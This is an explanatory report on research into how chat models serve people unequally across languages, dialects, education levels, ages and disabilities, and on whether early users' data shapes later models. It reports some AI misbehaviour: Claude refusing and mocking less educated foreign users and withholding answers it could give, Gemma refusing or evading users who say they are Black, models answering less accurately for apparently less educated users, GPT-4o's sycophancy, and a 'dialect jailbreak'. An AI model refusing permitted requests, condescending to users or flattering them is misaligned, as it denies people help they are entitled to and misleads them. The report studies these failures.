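GPT-4o eliminated most of the extra tokens that GPT-4 needed for India's larger languages, but it uses slightly more tokens than GPT-4 for Santali written in its own Ol Chiki script. Sarvam's figures show that a tokenizer can handle Santali almost as efficiently as Hindi if its makers include enough of the language. Rare scripts are only one cause of high token counts, since Mizo uses Latin letters and still needs nearly twice as many tokens as English. *Measuring the Tokenization Premium* (2026) found that Yoruba, also written in Latin letters, had the highest token ratio of the languages it tested on GPT-4o.

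Somide found that some African languages also need many more tokens per word than English. Amharic needs 7.4 times as many on GPT-5's tokenizer and 2.5 times as many on that of Google's Gemma 4. These ratios probably overstate the difference, because languages vary in how many words they need to say the same thing. If Amharic uses three words where English uses four, it needs about 5.5 times as many tokens as English for the same text on GPT-5.

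People who use a free app do not pay by the token, so the extra cost falls mainly on those who want to build a service on a model, such as a clinic that needs an Amharic advice line. The choice of model can affect the cost more than the language does, since Arimbur and colleagues' helpline would cost only about $54 a month in Odia on Sarvam 105B. They did not compare the quality of the answers.

It is less clear whether extra tokens also make the answers worse. *The Invisible Language Tax* (2026) cites a study of 16 African languages by Lundin and colleagues, in which models were less accurate in the languages that took more tokens per word. But languages with little text online tend to have both problems, so the lack of text could explain the pattern. Arimbur and colleagues also cite research showing that using fewer tokens does not by itself make a model better.

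### How large the gap is in 2026

The size of the gap now depends heavily on the model and the task. *DeepSEA* (2026) tested models in 12 Southeast Asian languages. Google's Gemini 3 Flash scored above 92% in mathematics and above 83% in science in all of them. Gemma 3 27B, a smaller Google model that anyone can download, did well in the larger languages but fell to 68.8% in mathematics in Ilocano, a language of the northern Philippines. Scores for answering questions were lowest in Burmese, Khmer and Lao, and summaries in those languages were also weak. Summarising is probably harder than mathematics in these languages because a good summary requires command of the language itself, whereas a model that has understood a sum can do the working as it would in English.

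Models differ in a similar way on medical questions. In *HealMed* (2026), companies' closed models averaged between 79% and 84% in Thai, Swahili and Zulu, while no open or specialised medical model averaged more than 60%. The best open model, Qwen3-32B, scored 21.7 percentage points lower in those three languages than in English and five other well-resourced languages. A clinic that runs an open model on its own computer, to save money or protect patients' privacy, may therefore have a much larger language gap than one that pays for a leading model.

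A gap between languages that has closed on exam questions can reopen when companies add new abilities to their models. *OmnilingualGAIA2* (2026) tested agents on tasks with several steps. On one measure, the Chinese model Kimi 2.6 scored 51.7 in English but about 37 in Spanish, German and French, which are among the best-resourced languages. In a long task, one misunderstood instruction can spoil every later step, which may be why a small weakness in a language lowers scores so much.

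Burkert and colleagues found that models still performed much worse in low-resource languages, but that the gap was shrinking with successive models. Stronger models have come out since these tests, so some gaps may already be smaller. *Lost in the Tower of Babel* (2026) found that companies' claims about which languages a model supports were least reliable for the hardest low-resource languages, so users can't easily tell from advertising how well a model works in their language. The best model also depended on the task, with GPT-5.4 leading in translation and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite in writing the hardest languages.

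### What early users did in each country

Test scores cannot show which languages people choose when they use a chat model. The broadest evidence comes from Daepp and Slaughter, who studied conversations with Microsoft's free Bing Copilot between April and September 2024. They sampled up to 250 random users from each country and up to 20 conversations from each user, for a total of 54,841 users and 686,722 conversations from 227 countries and territories. To study regular users, they included only people with at least five conversations.

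Software identified the language of each conversation, and a language model sorted the conversations by purpose. The model's labels matched one researcher's 73.8% of the time, slightly more often than the two researchers' labels matched each other (69.8%).

Schooling was the main purpose for most users in two-thirds of the countries, and its share tended to be higher in poorer ones (the correlation with national income per head was −0.64). Paid work also tended to be more common in poorer countries, but the link was weaker (−0.38). Leisure was more common in richer countries (0.69). Housework and personal care together were the main purpose for fewer than 10% of users.

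This reverses the usual finding about the early internet, where disadvantaged people spent more of their time on entertainment and less on learning. Daepp and Slaughter offer three explanations. Students may be the first to take up chatbots everywhere, and poorer countries were at an earlier stage of adoption. People in rich countries may have done their paid work on other chatbots and used Copilot for the rest. Or people's needs may really differ. If either of the first two explanations is right, much of the pattern could fade as more people start using chat models and switch between them.

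In Europe and the Americas, the share of users who wrote mainly in English was generally smaller than the estimated share of the population who know English. In Asia, Oceania and Africa, it was generally larger, and African languages were almost absent from the data.

Daepp and Slaughter compared how much each language was used with its average score across 15 models on MMLU-ProX, a translated test of knowledge and reasoning. Most languages that scored below about 65 were used less than a hundredth as often as English, however far below 65 they scored. Above that level, use generally rose with the score. The five African languages with scores averaged 41.3, compared with 58.1 for Asian languages and 64.6 for those of Europe and the Americas.

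The data are descriptive, as Daepp and Slaughter stress, so they do not show that people take up a chat model in their own language once it becomes good enough. Several other things could produce the same curve. Developers have more reason to improve models in languages that already have many paying users, so heavy use may raise scores as well as result from them. The sampling may also favor languages spoken in many countries. Spanish is the main language of about 20 countries and could supply up to 5,000 of the users, while Japanese could supply little more than 250. Languages that spread through European empires tend both to be spoken in many countries and to have high scores. Arabic is evidence against this explanation, since it is an official language in more than 20 countries and still appeared less than a hundredth as often as English.

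The heavy use of English in Africa and Asia may also have a less troubling cause. Early users there were probably better educated than their neighbours and more likely to know English. Many were students, and those at English-language schools would naturally paste in questions in English, however well the model handles Yoruba. Early users in Europe were probably also more likely than their neighbours to know English, yet they tended to write in their own languages. This fits the idea that people use their own language when a model handles it well, but most European pupils also study in their own language.

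The people most affected by a language barrier are missing from the data. Someone who tried Copilot twice in Hausa, got poor answers and gave up had too few conversations to be included. A person who speaks only Hausa can't switch to English, as a bilingual student can with little loss. The records are also more than two years old, and models have since improved most in some of the languages they handled poorly then.

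### How much language explains of the gap between countries

If poor service in local languages keeps people away, use should be lower in countries where low-resource languages predominate, even after allowing for poverty. *AI Diffusion in Low Resource Language Countries* (Misra, Zamir and colleagues, 2025) tested this with Microsoft's estimates for 147 economies. In 2025, 9.9% of working-age people used AI in the countries the paper classed as low-resource, compared with 21.3% elsewhere.

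Low-resource countries are also poorer, so Misra and colleagues gave more weight to comparison countries with similar income per head, access to electricity, internet use and age. This reduced the gap from 11.4 percentage points to 2.1. Language may therefore account for about a fifth of the raw difference, and the rest is associated with income, infrastructure and age.

Misra and colleagues describe the remaining gap as a shortfall of about 20%, which they calculated by dividing 2.1 points by the roughly 10% of people in low-resource countries who used AI. Actual use was about 17% lower than the 12.1% their model predicts without the language disadvantage. The estimate is also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 4% to 38% on their measure. In two of the four statistical methods they tried, the interval just included zero. After weighting, the comparison group carried only as much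 information as about 21 countries would.

The controls do not include education or literacy. Adults who read with difficulty are less likely to use a chat model in any language, and two countries with the same income can have very different schools. The gap is only two points, so a modest difference in schooling could produce much of it. Liu and Wang found that literacy and English proficiency were among the features most strongly linked to ChatGPT use, so a comparison like this one should control for both.

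Other problems may make the gap look too small. Misra and colleagues gave each country a single main language. Nigeria and Senegal count as high-resource because their official languages are English and French, although many people there speak Hausa or Wolof at home. If language holds those people back, their low use lowers measured use in the high-resource group. Indonesia counts as low-resource, even though the paper names Indonesian as a language with a moderate amount of text. They tried other ways of classifying countries and got similar or larger gaps, but that does not make up for the missing data on schooling.

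The Philippines also counts as low-resource, despite its heavy use of ChatGPT, which Liu and Wang attributed to its outsourcing industry. Much of that industry's work is in English. Knowing a second language can let a whole group of workers avoid the language barrier, which helps to explain why the average effect is modest, but people in the same country who don't know English still face it.

Misra and colleagues found no clear change in the gap from 2024 to 2025, although models were improving in many languages. One year may be too short for people to notice that a model now works well in their language. The estimate was also too uncertain to rule out a change of a percentage point in either direction.

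### Whether better Japanese brought more Japanese users

Chat models have become much better at Japanese, and AI use in Japan has grown. On a widely used test of general knowledge, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored about 70% in English and 50% in Japanese in March 2023. By August 2024, GPT-4o scored 89% in English and 80% in Japanese. On a harder version of the test a year later, GPT-5 scored 87% in Japanese, two points more than in English. Microsoft estimates that the share of working-age people in Japan who use AI grew by 34% between the first half of 2025 and early 2026, compared with about 18% worldwide, and attributes part of Japan's rise to the models' improved Japanese.

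The timing fits this explanation only loosely. More than half of the original 20-point gap had closed by August 2024, well before the rise that Microsoft describes, and Japan's biggest gain, 3.4 percentage points, came in early 2026, two quarters after GPT-5. People may have needed time to hear about the improvement. But GPT-5 also scored about 10 points higher than GPT-4o in English on the harder test, so Japanese users may have responded to a more capable model rather than to better Japanese.

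Microsoft mentions new national policies and a wider choice of AI products. Its chart of Japanese use also marks the release of ChatGPT's image generator, which people can use with very little text. In Microsoft's figures, the number of code changes that programmers in Japan sent to GitHub also rose by 129% in a year, while the worldwide number rose by 78%. This is weak evidence about language, because programmers work largely in programming languages and often read English.

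Comparing Japan with Mongolia and Laos further weakens the language explanation. Microsoft estimates that use grew by 32% in Mongolia and 31% in Laos over the same period, almost as fast as in Japan, even though Lao was still one of the weakest languages in *DeepSEA*. Growth from a low starting point looks large in percentage terms, and models may also have improved in Lao. Still, use can grow quickly without models being as good in the local language as in English.

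Daepp and Slaughter suggest treating the release of an improved model as a natural experiment. India would suit this well, because a new model can be much better than the last in one Indian language but no better in another. Researchers could track use over the same months among speakers of both languages with similar schooling and incomes. National policy, prices and new features would affect both groups, so if use rose more among speakers of the language the model had improved in, that improvement would be the most likely reason.

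## How well chat models serve people by dialect, education, age and disability

Chat models generally handle English best, but they could still serve English speakers unequally for three reasons. People write English differently, and their wording could change the answer, as when a model misreads a symptom that a patient describes in everyday terms. The model could also infer who is asking and answer a cleaner differently from a professor. Or it could answer everyone equally well, but the app could make it hard for people who have trouble seeing or typing to enter the question or take in the reply.

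Each problem needs a different solution. Software can reword a question before the model answers it, developers can train a model to disregard a user's background, and designers can fix an app. The causes overlap in ordinary use because a dialect affects how a question is worded and can also indicate who is asking. Researchers therefore separate the causes with constructed tests that change one thing at a time, and most of the evidence comes from these tests rather than from people's own conversations.

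### What richer and poorer people write

*The AI Gap* (Bassignana, Cercas Curry and Hovy, 2025) is the best source on real use. It surveyed 1,000 native English speakers in Britain and the United States through Prolific and asked each for their last ten requests to a chatbot, which produced 6,482 prompts. Respondents also placed themselves on a ten-rung ladder of social standing, which the paper divided into lower class (rungs 1 to 3), middle class (4 to 7) and upper class (8 to 10).

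| | Lower | Middle | Upper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average words per prompt | 27.0 | 22.3 | 18.4 |
| Concreteness of words (1 = abstract, 5 = concrete) | 2.66 | 2.63 | 2.57 |
| Prompts with greetings or similar phrases | 6.3% | 5.1% | 4.3% |
| Prompts with jargon | 3.3% | 4.2% | 4.9% |

The lower and upper groups differed in length and concreteness by more than chance would explain, though the difference in concreteness was very small. The differences in greetings and jargon could be due to chance, although the paper's abstract presents greetings as a sign that poorer people treat chatbots more like humans.

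The upper group used chatbots more often. The middle and upper groups used them more for writing, coding and analysing data, while the lower group used them more for entertainment, casual conversation and general knowledge. One person in the lower group asked for "the best way to reduce my debt", while one in the upper group asked "how long should I invest for?"

These findings don't show that anyone got a worse answer, because Bassignana and colleagues did not score the replies. Longer prompts might help if the extra nine words describe the person's situation. The gap in length may also come from the tasks, since a question about debt needs more explaining than a request for a wine to go with tuna. Some respondents may also have made up their prompts or had a chatbot write them.

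The researchers also trained a simple program to guess a writer's class from the words in a prompt. It scored 39 out of 100, compared with 25 for always guessing the largest group. A single prompt therefore reveals a little about the writer's class, partly through its topic. A large model with months of stored conversations would have much more information from which to infer class.

### Medical advice and the patient's own words

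Medicine is a good place to look for effects of wording, because two messages that describe the same illness should get the same advice. In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) made nine kinds of edit to patients' messages without changing the medical facts. The messages were health questions from Reddit and questions attached to computer-written summaries of cancer cases. GPT-4, two Llama 3 models and a medical model replied, and software recorded whether each reply told the patient to manage the problem at home.

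Models sometimes change their advice even when they get the same message twice. The researchers subtracted this background rate, so the table shows only the additional changes, in percentage points.

| Edit to the message | Advice on managing at home changed | Changed towards less care |
|---|---|---|
| Dramatic, colourful wording | 12.9 | 6.5 |
| Hesitant wording | 9.8 | 3.0 |
| Patient's gender swapped | 7.8 | 5.2 |
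| Typing errors | 7.0 | 1.0 |
| Extra spaces | 6.4 | 3.6 |
| All lower case | 6.0 | 5.2 |
| All capitals | 5.4 | 3.6 |

Typing errors made the advice less stable, but the shift towards telling patients to manage at home was small enough to be due to chance. Informal style did more harm, and colourful wording had the largest effect. Many of the changes caused by colourful wording were errors when judged against clinicians' answers. Extra spaces led to about 7% more errors for female patients than for male patients.

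The typing errors and stray spaces were meant to represent patients with limited English or little practice with computers. The test is weak evidence about those patients, because swapping a patient's gender changed the advice about as often as typing errors did. The models seem to have been sensitive to almost any edit. In a second test, where software played the patient in a conversation, diagnostic accuracy fell by roughly seven points both with typing errors and with text in all capitals. Gourabathina and colleagues say they wanted to show that answers change, not that a particular edit reliably makes them worse.

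Doctors also respond to how patients talk, so a fair comparison has to include doctors. *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025) gave clinicians and models the same altered cases. The models changed their treatment advice more than the clinicians did when gender or style changed but the medical content did not.

GPT-4 and Llama 3 are now old, but *Same Illness, Different Voice* (Singh, Deka and Chennareddy, 2026) found a similar weakness in 12 open models, some of them newer. The study took 1,000 questions from a set based on American medical licensing exams and had another model retell each case in three ways. One version sounded like a clinician's note, one like a patient with money and work troubles, and one like a patient who spoke of family and tradition and used bodily metaphors. Accuracy was 63.5% for the clinician's version, 54.6% for the patient with money and work troubles, and 53.1% for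 the third. On average, the two patient versions led to about 26% more wrong answers than the clinician's version.

In one case, the first version was a clinician's note that recorded "no hallucinations" for a man with dementia. In the third version, the patient said he did not see "phantoms or spirits that are not there". Eight of 11 models correctly diagnosed Pick's disease from the first version. Given the third, eight of 11 chose Lewy body dementia, which typically causes visual hallucinations. They apparently treated the mention of spirits as a symptom, although the patient had denied seeing any.

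The pat 'versions were more than twice as long as the clinical ones and often added details such as a home remedy, so wording may not explain the whole gap. But the gap did not grow with length or the number of additions, and it was still 6.8 points in 84 cases where the retelling happened to include the entire original text. Real patients did not write any of the versions. Three physicians who checked a sample found no missing or altered facts, but they rated the third version the least realistic.

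Telling a model to ignore the patient's way of speaking narrowed the gap by only 14%, and only because it made answers to the clinical version worse. When the same model first rewrote the patient's account as a clinical note and then answered from the note, the gap fell from 9.8 to 4.7 points, and accuracy on the patients' versions rose by 3.9 points. The models could evidently use more of what patients told them than they did when answering directly, so patients should not have to learn to talk like doctors. However, the models sometimes invented plausible details when rewriting, which is dangerous in a medical record.

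All 12 models were small, with at most 24 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model). The larger ones were more accurate overall, but their gap was no smaller. This range of sizes is too narrow to predict how the leading commercial models would do.

### Weak English and weaker answers

Outside medicine, wording has a smaller effect. *Lost in Translation* (Zhou, Lin and Jurgens, 2026) used real requests to chatbots, most of them for help with writing. A model translated each Chinese request into several English versions, from very poor to excellent, so the poor English was not written by real users. Then 34 open models answered a random 5,000 of these versions, and another model scored the answers from 1 to 5.

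The researchers graded each request from 1 to 4 on features including its content, vocabulary, grammar and mechanics (spelling, punctuation and capitals). Each one-grade increase on a feature was associated with an answer 0.04 to 0.14 points better. If each step has the same effect, raising a feature from 1 to 4 would add 0.12 to 0.42 points. A tenfold increase in model size was associated with a gain of 0.21 points, so a person with weak English may in effect be using a noticeably smaller model.

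Grammar seems to matter less than one might expect. In pairs of requests with similar meanings, better grammar went with slightly worse answers. Content and mechanics had more effect than grammar in the main analysis. "Content" means relevant, well-developed ideas, and a vague request gives any helper, including a human, less to work with. Human raters gave the translations 4.13 out of 5 for keeping the original meaning, so some of the poor versions may have lost information that a good answer needed.

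The models rarely copied spelling mistakes into their answers, but they did reproduce poor organisation and limited vocabulary. Whether that harms the user depends on who will read the text. Simple words help Teresa, the hypothetical cleaner, understand a letter from her landlord. But if she wants to reply, she may be using the model because she cannot write a formal letter, and a draft in her own simple vocabulary would not meet that need. Models could do both tasks better if they prompted users to say who the reader is.

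The scores cover only the first answer. A user can ask for a more formal letter, but she has to notice that the first one is too plain, and each extra round takes time. The scores came from a model and correlated only moderately with human judges' scores (0.55). The model may also rate elaborate writing higher than a reader with little English would.

### When a model responds to who is asking

Researchers test whether models answer people differently for reasons other than wording by keeping the question fixed and changing what the model is told about the user. *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara, 2024) put short user biographies before 1,817 multiple-choice questions. The biographies varied in education level, home country and whether the person was a native English speaker.

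GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B all answered significantly fewer questions about common misconceptions correctly when a biography described the user as less educated or a non-native speaker than when there was no biography. The pattern was weaker on school science questions, where GPT-4's slightly lower accuracy for less educated users could have been due to chance. Accuracy was lowest for users who were both less educated and non-native speakers. Nationality mattered less among the highly educated. Claude did worse for Iranians but better than its baseline for Chinese users, while GPT-4 and Llama showed almost no difference by country.

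Refusals were mainly a problem with Claude. It declined to answer less educated foreign users almost 11% of the time, compared with 3.6% when it was given no user biography. GPT-4 and Llama refused these users no more often than anyone else. Of Claude's refusals to less educated users, 44% were condescending or mocking, and it told one user that a question seemed "outside the scope of your life experiences in your small village". Claude answered the same question correctly for other users, so it withheld an answer it was able to give.

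Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that human feedback may be part of the cause. Raters who know little about a subject may reward answers that confirm what they already believe, which would teach a model to give less accurate answers to people who seem less educated.

These results describe models from early 2024 in an artificial situation. Few people introduce themselves before asking a science question, and another model wrote most of the biographies, some of which were caricatures. The situation has become less artificial now that ChatGPT and other products can remember facts about a user between conversations.

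A person's dialect can also affect how models describe and treat them. *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) gave 12 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, tweets in African American English and in standard American English and asked what the writers were like. Many of the tweets came in pairs with the same meaning. The models linked African American English with words such as "lazy" and "dirty" and with less prestigious jobs. In imaginary trials where a tweet was the only evidence, they convicted 68.7% of the writers who used African American English and 62.1% of those who used standard American English. When asked about African Americans explicitly, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 described them only in positive terms, so training with human feedback had apparently removed the open prejudice but not the hidden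 prejudice against the dialect.

This constructed test measured judgements about speakers, not the quality of the answers they get, so it does not show that a chat model would give a speaker of African American English worse help with a tax form. Such judgements could still harm people who never use a chat model. If an employer has a model rank written applications, an applicant's dialect could lower her ranking.

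*Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, 2026) studied that kind of ranking by having Llama 3.1 8B, DeepSeek-V3 and a small GPT model rate 2,019 pairs of tweets on 12 traits. The models still rated the dialect more harshly, and the difference was larger when they were given both tweets together, as they would be when comparing applicants. Extra training to rate both versions alike reduced the bias on some traits when the models rated one tweet at a time, but it worked less reliably in side-by-side comparisons. All three models date from 2024, so the results are weak evidence about the models people use now.

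### Sounding like a group and saying that one belongs to it

*Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) compared two kinds of clue about a user, what he says about himself and the dialect he writes in. Google's Gemma 3 12B and the Chinese model Qwen3-VL 8B were asked to complete sentences about gender, race, religion and politics. In some requests the user said he was a Black, White or Singaporean man who worked in sales. In others he said nothing about himself and wrote the instruction in African American English, Singaporean English or standard English.

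Gemma was 7.5 percentage points more likely to refuse a man who said he was Black than one who said he was White, while Qwen never refused. Refusals nearly disappeared when the request was in a dialect, which Haq and Saldías call a "dialect jailbreak".

The paper's own counts suggest a simpler explanation, that most of the difference is between requests with and without an introduction. Out of about 2,200 requests of each kind, Gemma neither completed the sentence nor refused outright 630 times when the user said he was Black, for example asking for "the full prompt" instead. The average for the White and Singaporean introductions was 424. Without an introduction, the figure was 116 for African American English, 95 for standard English and 16 for Singaporean English. African American English did slightly worse than standard English, so using it did not get more requests completed. The roughly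 200 extra failures for the Black user are still a real difference in treatment, though nearly all were evasions or requests for more text. Only 38 of the 1,743 failures in the whole test were outright refusals.

The models also answered prompts in dialect a little more bluntly. When told that the user was Black or Singaporean, they mostly wrote vaguely of a politician's "legal trouble", but when the prompt was in dialect, they mentioned his conviction and prison term. Haq and Saldías see this as a loss of protection, though the blunter answers are also more informative. The study used a single scripted line for each dialect, so real speakers may get different results.

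In other tests too, whether a model appears biased can depend on the kind of clue it gets about the user. *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues, 2026) gave seven models the same questions and signalled the user's age, gender or race in six ways, including names, outright statements and earlier conversations. On one health question, Gemma 3 27B answered "yes" when given no information about the user. When users stated their gender, it answered "no" to women, men and non-binary people alike. When they gave only a name, it answered "yes" to those with typically male names and "no" to the rest.

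Across all the tests, the most explicit clues produced the largest differences, but real users seldom give them. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) also found that testing with names, dialect, past conversations or stated identity leads to different conclusions. Poole-Dayan and colleagues used biographies, which are among the more explicit clues, so their results probably overstate the differences most people experience. The results may be closer to what happens to people who let a chat model store facts about them.

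### When the interface gets in the way

Even a good chat model is of little use to someone who struggles to type questions or read answers. In the Stanford interviews, some non-adopters reported trouble with typing and reading. Equipment adds to the problem. Bassignana and colleagues found that people in the lower group were about as likely as everyone else to use a smartphone daily but less likely to use a laptop or tablet, so more of them probably depend on a small screen and keyboard.

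A long answer is a much bigger obstacle for blind people than for sighted people, even if the text is equally good. Blind people commonly use a screen reader, a program that reads the screen aloud. At an ordinary speaking pace of 150 words a minute, listening to a 500-word answer takes over three minutes, while a sighted person can find the date she needs in a few seconds. Practised users play speech much faster and jump between headings, but they can jump only if the app marks the headings in a way the program can detect. Chat models also display an answer piece by piece as they produce it, and a badly designed app may make the screen reader start over, talk over itself or stay silent.

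Speaking to a chat model instead of typing may help people with low literacy, stiff fingers or poor sight. But many voice services first turn speech into text, and Haq and Saldías cite research showing that speech recognition works less well for some varieties of English than for others. Small differences in accuracy add up over a sentence. If a system gets 5% of words wrong for one speaker and 15% for another, and the errors are independent, it will transcribe a 20-word question correctly 36% of the time for the first speaker and 4% for the second. A chat model can often guess a garbled word from the rest of the sentence, but it is unlikely to recover a surname, a drug name or a sum of money, which are often the words that matter most.

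Age is harder to separate from experience. The low confidence of older chatbot users in Pew's survey could come from small type, hearing loss or less practice, and a larger font would solve only the first of these problems. Low confidence also doesn't show that they got worse answers.

For some disabled people, chat models remove barriers that older technology left in place. Be My Eyes, an app that connects blind people with sighted volunteers, began offering image descriptions from an OpenAI model in 2023. A user can photograph a food packet, hear the text read aloud and ask a follow-up question without waiting for a volunteer. The existence of the service does not show how often the descriptions are right, and a blind user has no easy way to check them. An error about the dose on a medicine bottle could therefore be more dangerous for a blind user than for a sighted person, who can look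 again.

Chat models can also rewrite difficult text in plain language for people who find reading hard. In a constructed comparison, *ReLay* (2026) tested ways of tailoring plain-language summaries to a particular reader. Describing the reader in a short life story instead of a list of facts improved the summaries' factual coverage for several models, with GPT-4o's score rising from 0.515 to 0.582. But among models that reinforced a bias at least once, the odds of doing so were about 31 times as high with the life story. This ratio does not show how common such cases were, and they may have been rare.

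Information about a user, such as her schooling, can help a model adapt a text to her, but it can also lead the model to rely on stereotypes. She can avoid much of this risk by asking for short sentences and common words without mentioning her schooling, provided she knows she can ask for them.

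## Whether early users' data decides what chat models become good at

One possible reason chat models serve some people badly is that those people supply little of the data developers learn from. If they then stop using chat models, they supply even less, and the next version may suit them worse. Zhou and colleagues fear that non-adopters' needs will stay unmet while "their future participation continues to decline". This feedback loop has five steps, and the evidence is weaker for the later ones.

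| Step | Evidence from chat models in public use |
|---|---|
| Some groups use chat models more than others | Strong, from surveys and company records |
| Frequent users supply most of the conversations and ratings | Good for public data, but companies publish little about their own |
| The data changes what the model does | Observed for users as a whole, but only in experiments for particular groups |
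| The model serves the missing groups worse | Tests show gaps in service, but the cause is an inference |
| Badly served people leave | An inference |

### Whose conversations and ratings developers collect

Frequent users dominate interaction logs because they have more conversations. If one person has 50 conversations a month and another has one, a randomly chosen conversation is 50 times as likely to come from the first person.

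Public logs are also skewed. Researchers have used WildChat, a public collection of millions of conversations, to train models and build benchmarks. Its makers offered free use of OpenAI's models on Hugging Face, a website popular with AI developers, to people who agreed to share their conversations. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (Hicke and Tomlinson, 2026) compared WildChat with the conversations of about 12,000 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot in 2024. WildChat's users most resembled the most active Copilot users. WildChat and Copilot users differed greatly even when the comparison included only people who had used either service on ten days or fewer.

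| Share of conversations about | Bing Copilot | WildChat |
|---|---|---|
| Programming | 5.1% | 14.5% |
| Creative writing | 3.5% | 21.6% |
| Travel | 3.2% | 0.6% |
| Shopping | 1.7% | 0.6% |

A benchmark drawn from WildChat would therefore contain a lot of code and fiction and hardly any holiday planning. The comparison also suggests that this skew is a bigger problem for academic researchers, who depend on public logs, than for a company with a mass-market product, though even Copilot's logs contain no data from people who never used it.

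Developers get preference data from several kinds of people. Zhou and colleagues found that paid online raters are mostly adopters. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* confirms that the company also trains its models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users, who are adopters by definition. Other companies rely more on trained staff. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes a set of social chat models that developers repeatedly improved after launching them in July 2024. The developers took their main training signal from trained annotators and added signals from users' behaviour.

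Hiring non-adopters as raters would only partly solve the problem, because anyone who rates chat models for a living soon becomes an experienced user. A company that wants a beginner's view has to keep recruiting beginners.

### Whether different people prefer different answers

Who rates the answers matters only if people disagree about which are better. To study this, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries for *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024). In late 2023, they asked each person to hold six conversations with chat models: two about anything, two about the person's values and two about something controversial. Up to four of 21 models answered each opening message, and the person scored every answer on a sliding scale from "Terrible" to "Perfect".

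People from different backgrounds mostly raised overlapping subjects but ranked the models differently. One small Llama model ranked seven places lower among participants in Asia than overall, and a small Mistral model ranked seven places higher among those in Africa. Some of this variation is probably chance, since rankings also varied a good deal between random samples of 100 people.

The researchers then simulated what would happen if only some people chose the model. They repeatedly drew panels of 100 Americans or Britons, took the model each panel rated highest, and checked how well it suited everyone else. In the American sample, all-male panels tended to pick models that suited the population less well than representative panels' picks did. All-white panels picked models that suited the population slightly better on average but suited non-white people worse.

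When people saw the most popular model alongside three others, they preferred even that model at most 45% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) calls the result of training on pooled judgements "preference mediocrity", because a model built to please the average person may be slightly wrong for nearly everyone.

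PRISM has two weaknesses as evidence about non-adopters. Only 10% of participants were unfamiliar with language models, and the analyses compare people by traits such as gender, ethnicity and region, not by experience with chat models. The researchers also told the models to answer in no more than 50 words to keep length from influencing the scores, so PRISM cannot show whether inexperienced users would prefer shorter answers than ChatGPT normally gives.

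A larger and newer study, *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026), found that people's preferences between models differed most by age. In the study, 23,404 Americans and Britons talked to two unnamed models at once about a subject of their choice and picked the better one. On average, a model's rank in an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places out of 28, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium came first among Americans under 35 but fifth among those aged 55 and over. In Britain, it came second and tenth in the same age groups.

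Age is the difference most relevant to the loop, because older people use chat models least. A company that listened only to people under 35 could have chosen Magistral, which older people liked less. But Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came first overall and did especially well with older people, so a company that asked a broad sample could have pleased both younger and older people. The participants came from Prolific, where all three researchers work. Older people who take paid online studies are probably more comfortable with technology than others their age.

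### Whether one group's data makes a model worse for another

The clearest evidence that users' ratings can change a model in public use comes from April 2025, when an OpenAI update made GPT-4o sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. According to OpenAI, one of several changes in the update was an extra training signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company thinks that changes which looked good individually may have caused the problem in combination. OpenAI did not separate the ratings of different groups, so the episode does not show that one group's taste prevailed over another's.

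In *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback*, Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of each model they tested on simulated user feedback. One copy's feedback came from an audience of 90% Democrats and 10% Republicans, and the other's came from an audience with the proportions reversed. Both copies then answered 160 new survey questions on which the parties differ. Their answers differed on 12% to 41% of the questions, depending on the model. In every run, the copy trained mainly on Democratic feedback gave more Democratic answers on average.

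The size of the effect depended on how the researchers trained the models. With lighter training, the copies differed on less than 4% of questions. In a separate test on a smaller model, the copies disagreed on 32% of questions when each learned from its own audience and on 4% when both learned from the whole population. Companies could therefore limit the effect by pooling feedback, though this helps a group only if some of its members contribute. People who use no chat model have no such influence, unlike Republicans who dislike one model but can shape another by using it.

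The survey questions were about opinions, so the experiment does not show that a model trained by one group becomes less competent at another's tasks. Seegmiller and Preum came closer to testing this in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (2026). They divided WildChat's users into eight groups by when they first appeared and how many messages they sent a day. They trained small open models on 10,000 messages from one group, along with the answers OpenAI's models had given, and tested them on messages from another group. For comparison, they trained the same models on other messages from the test group.

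GPT-4o judged the answers and preferred the model trained on the matching group's data about 87% of the time, preferred the mismatched model 2% of the time, and otherwise called a tie. This seems to be strong evidence that early adopters' data produces models that suit early adopters, though there are reasons to expect a smaller effect in commercial models. The percentages measure how often a model won, not by how much. Some heavy users sent nearly the same request over and over, so the training data may have included near-copies of the test requests. The models had at most 14 billion parameters and were trained on 10,000 examples, far fewer than a large company uses. The results also apply more to a small company tuning its own model on its first customers than to ChatGPT.

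### How a badly served group can shrink

Even if a model serves a group badly, the loop needs a further step, in which the group's members leave. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, worked out mathematically when such departures would feed on themselves. They had speech recognition and similar systems in mind, and they described the number of users in each group with one equation:

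users next period = users now × share who stay + newcomers

The share of a group's users who stay falls as the group's error rises. After each period, the developer retrains the system on data from the remaining users to minimise the average error, the usual aim in machine learning. The average weights each group by its share of the data. If group A supplies 75% of the data and group B 25%, a change that lowers A's error by one point and raises B's by two lowers the average by a quarter of a point, so the developer would make it even with no intention of disadvantaging B.

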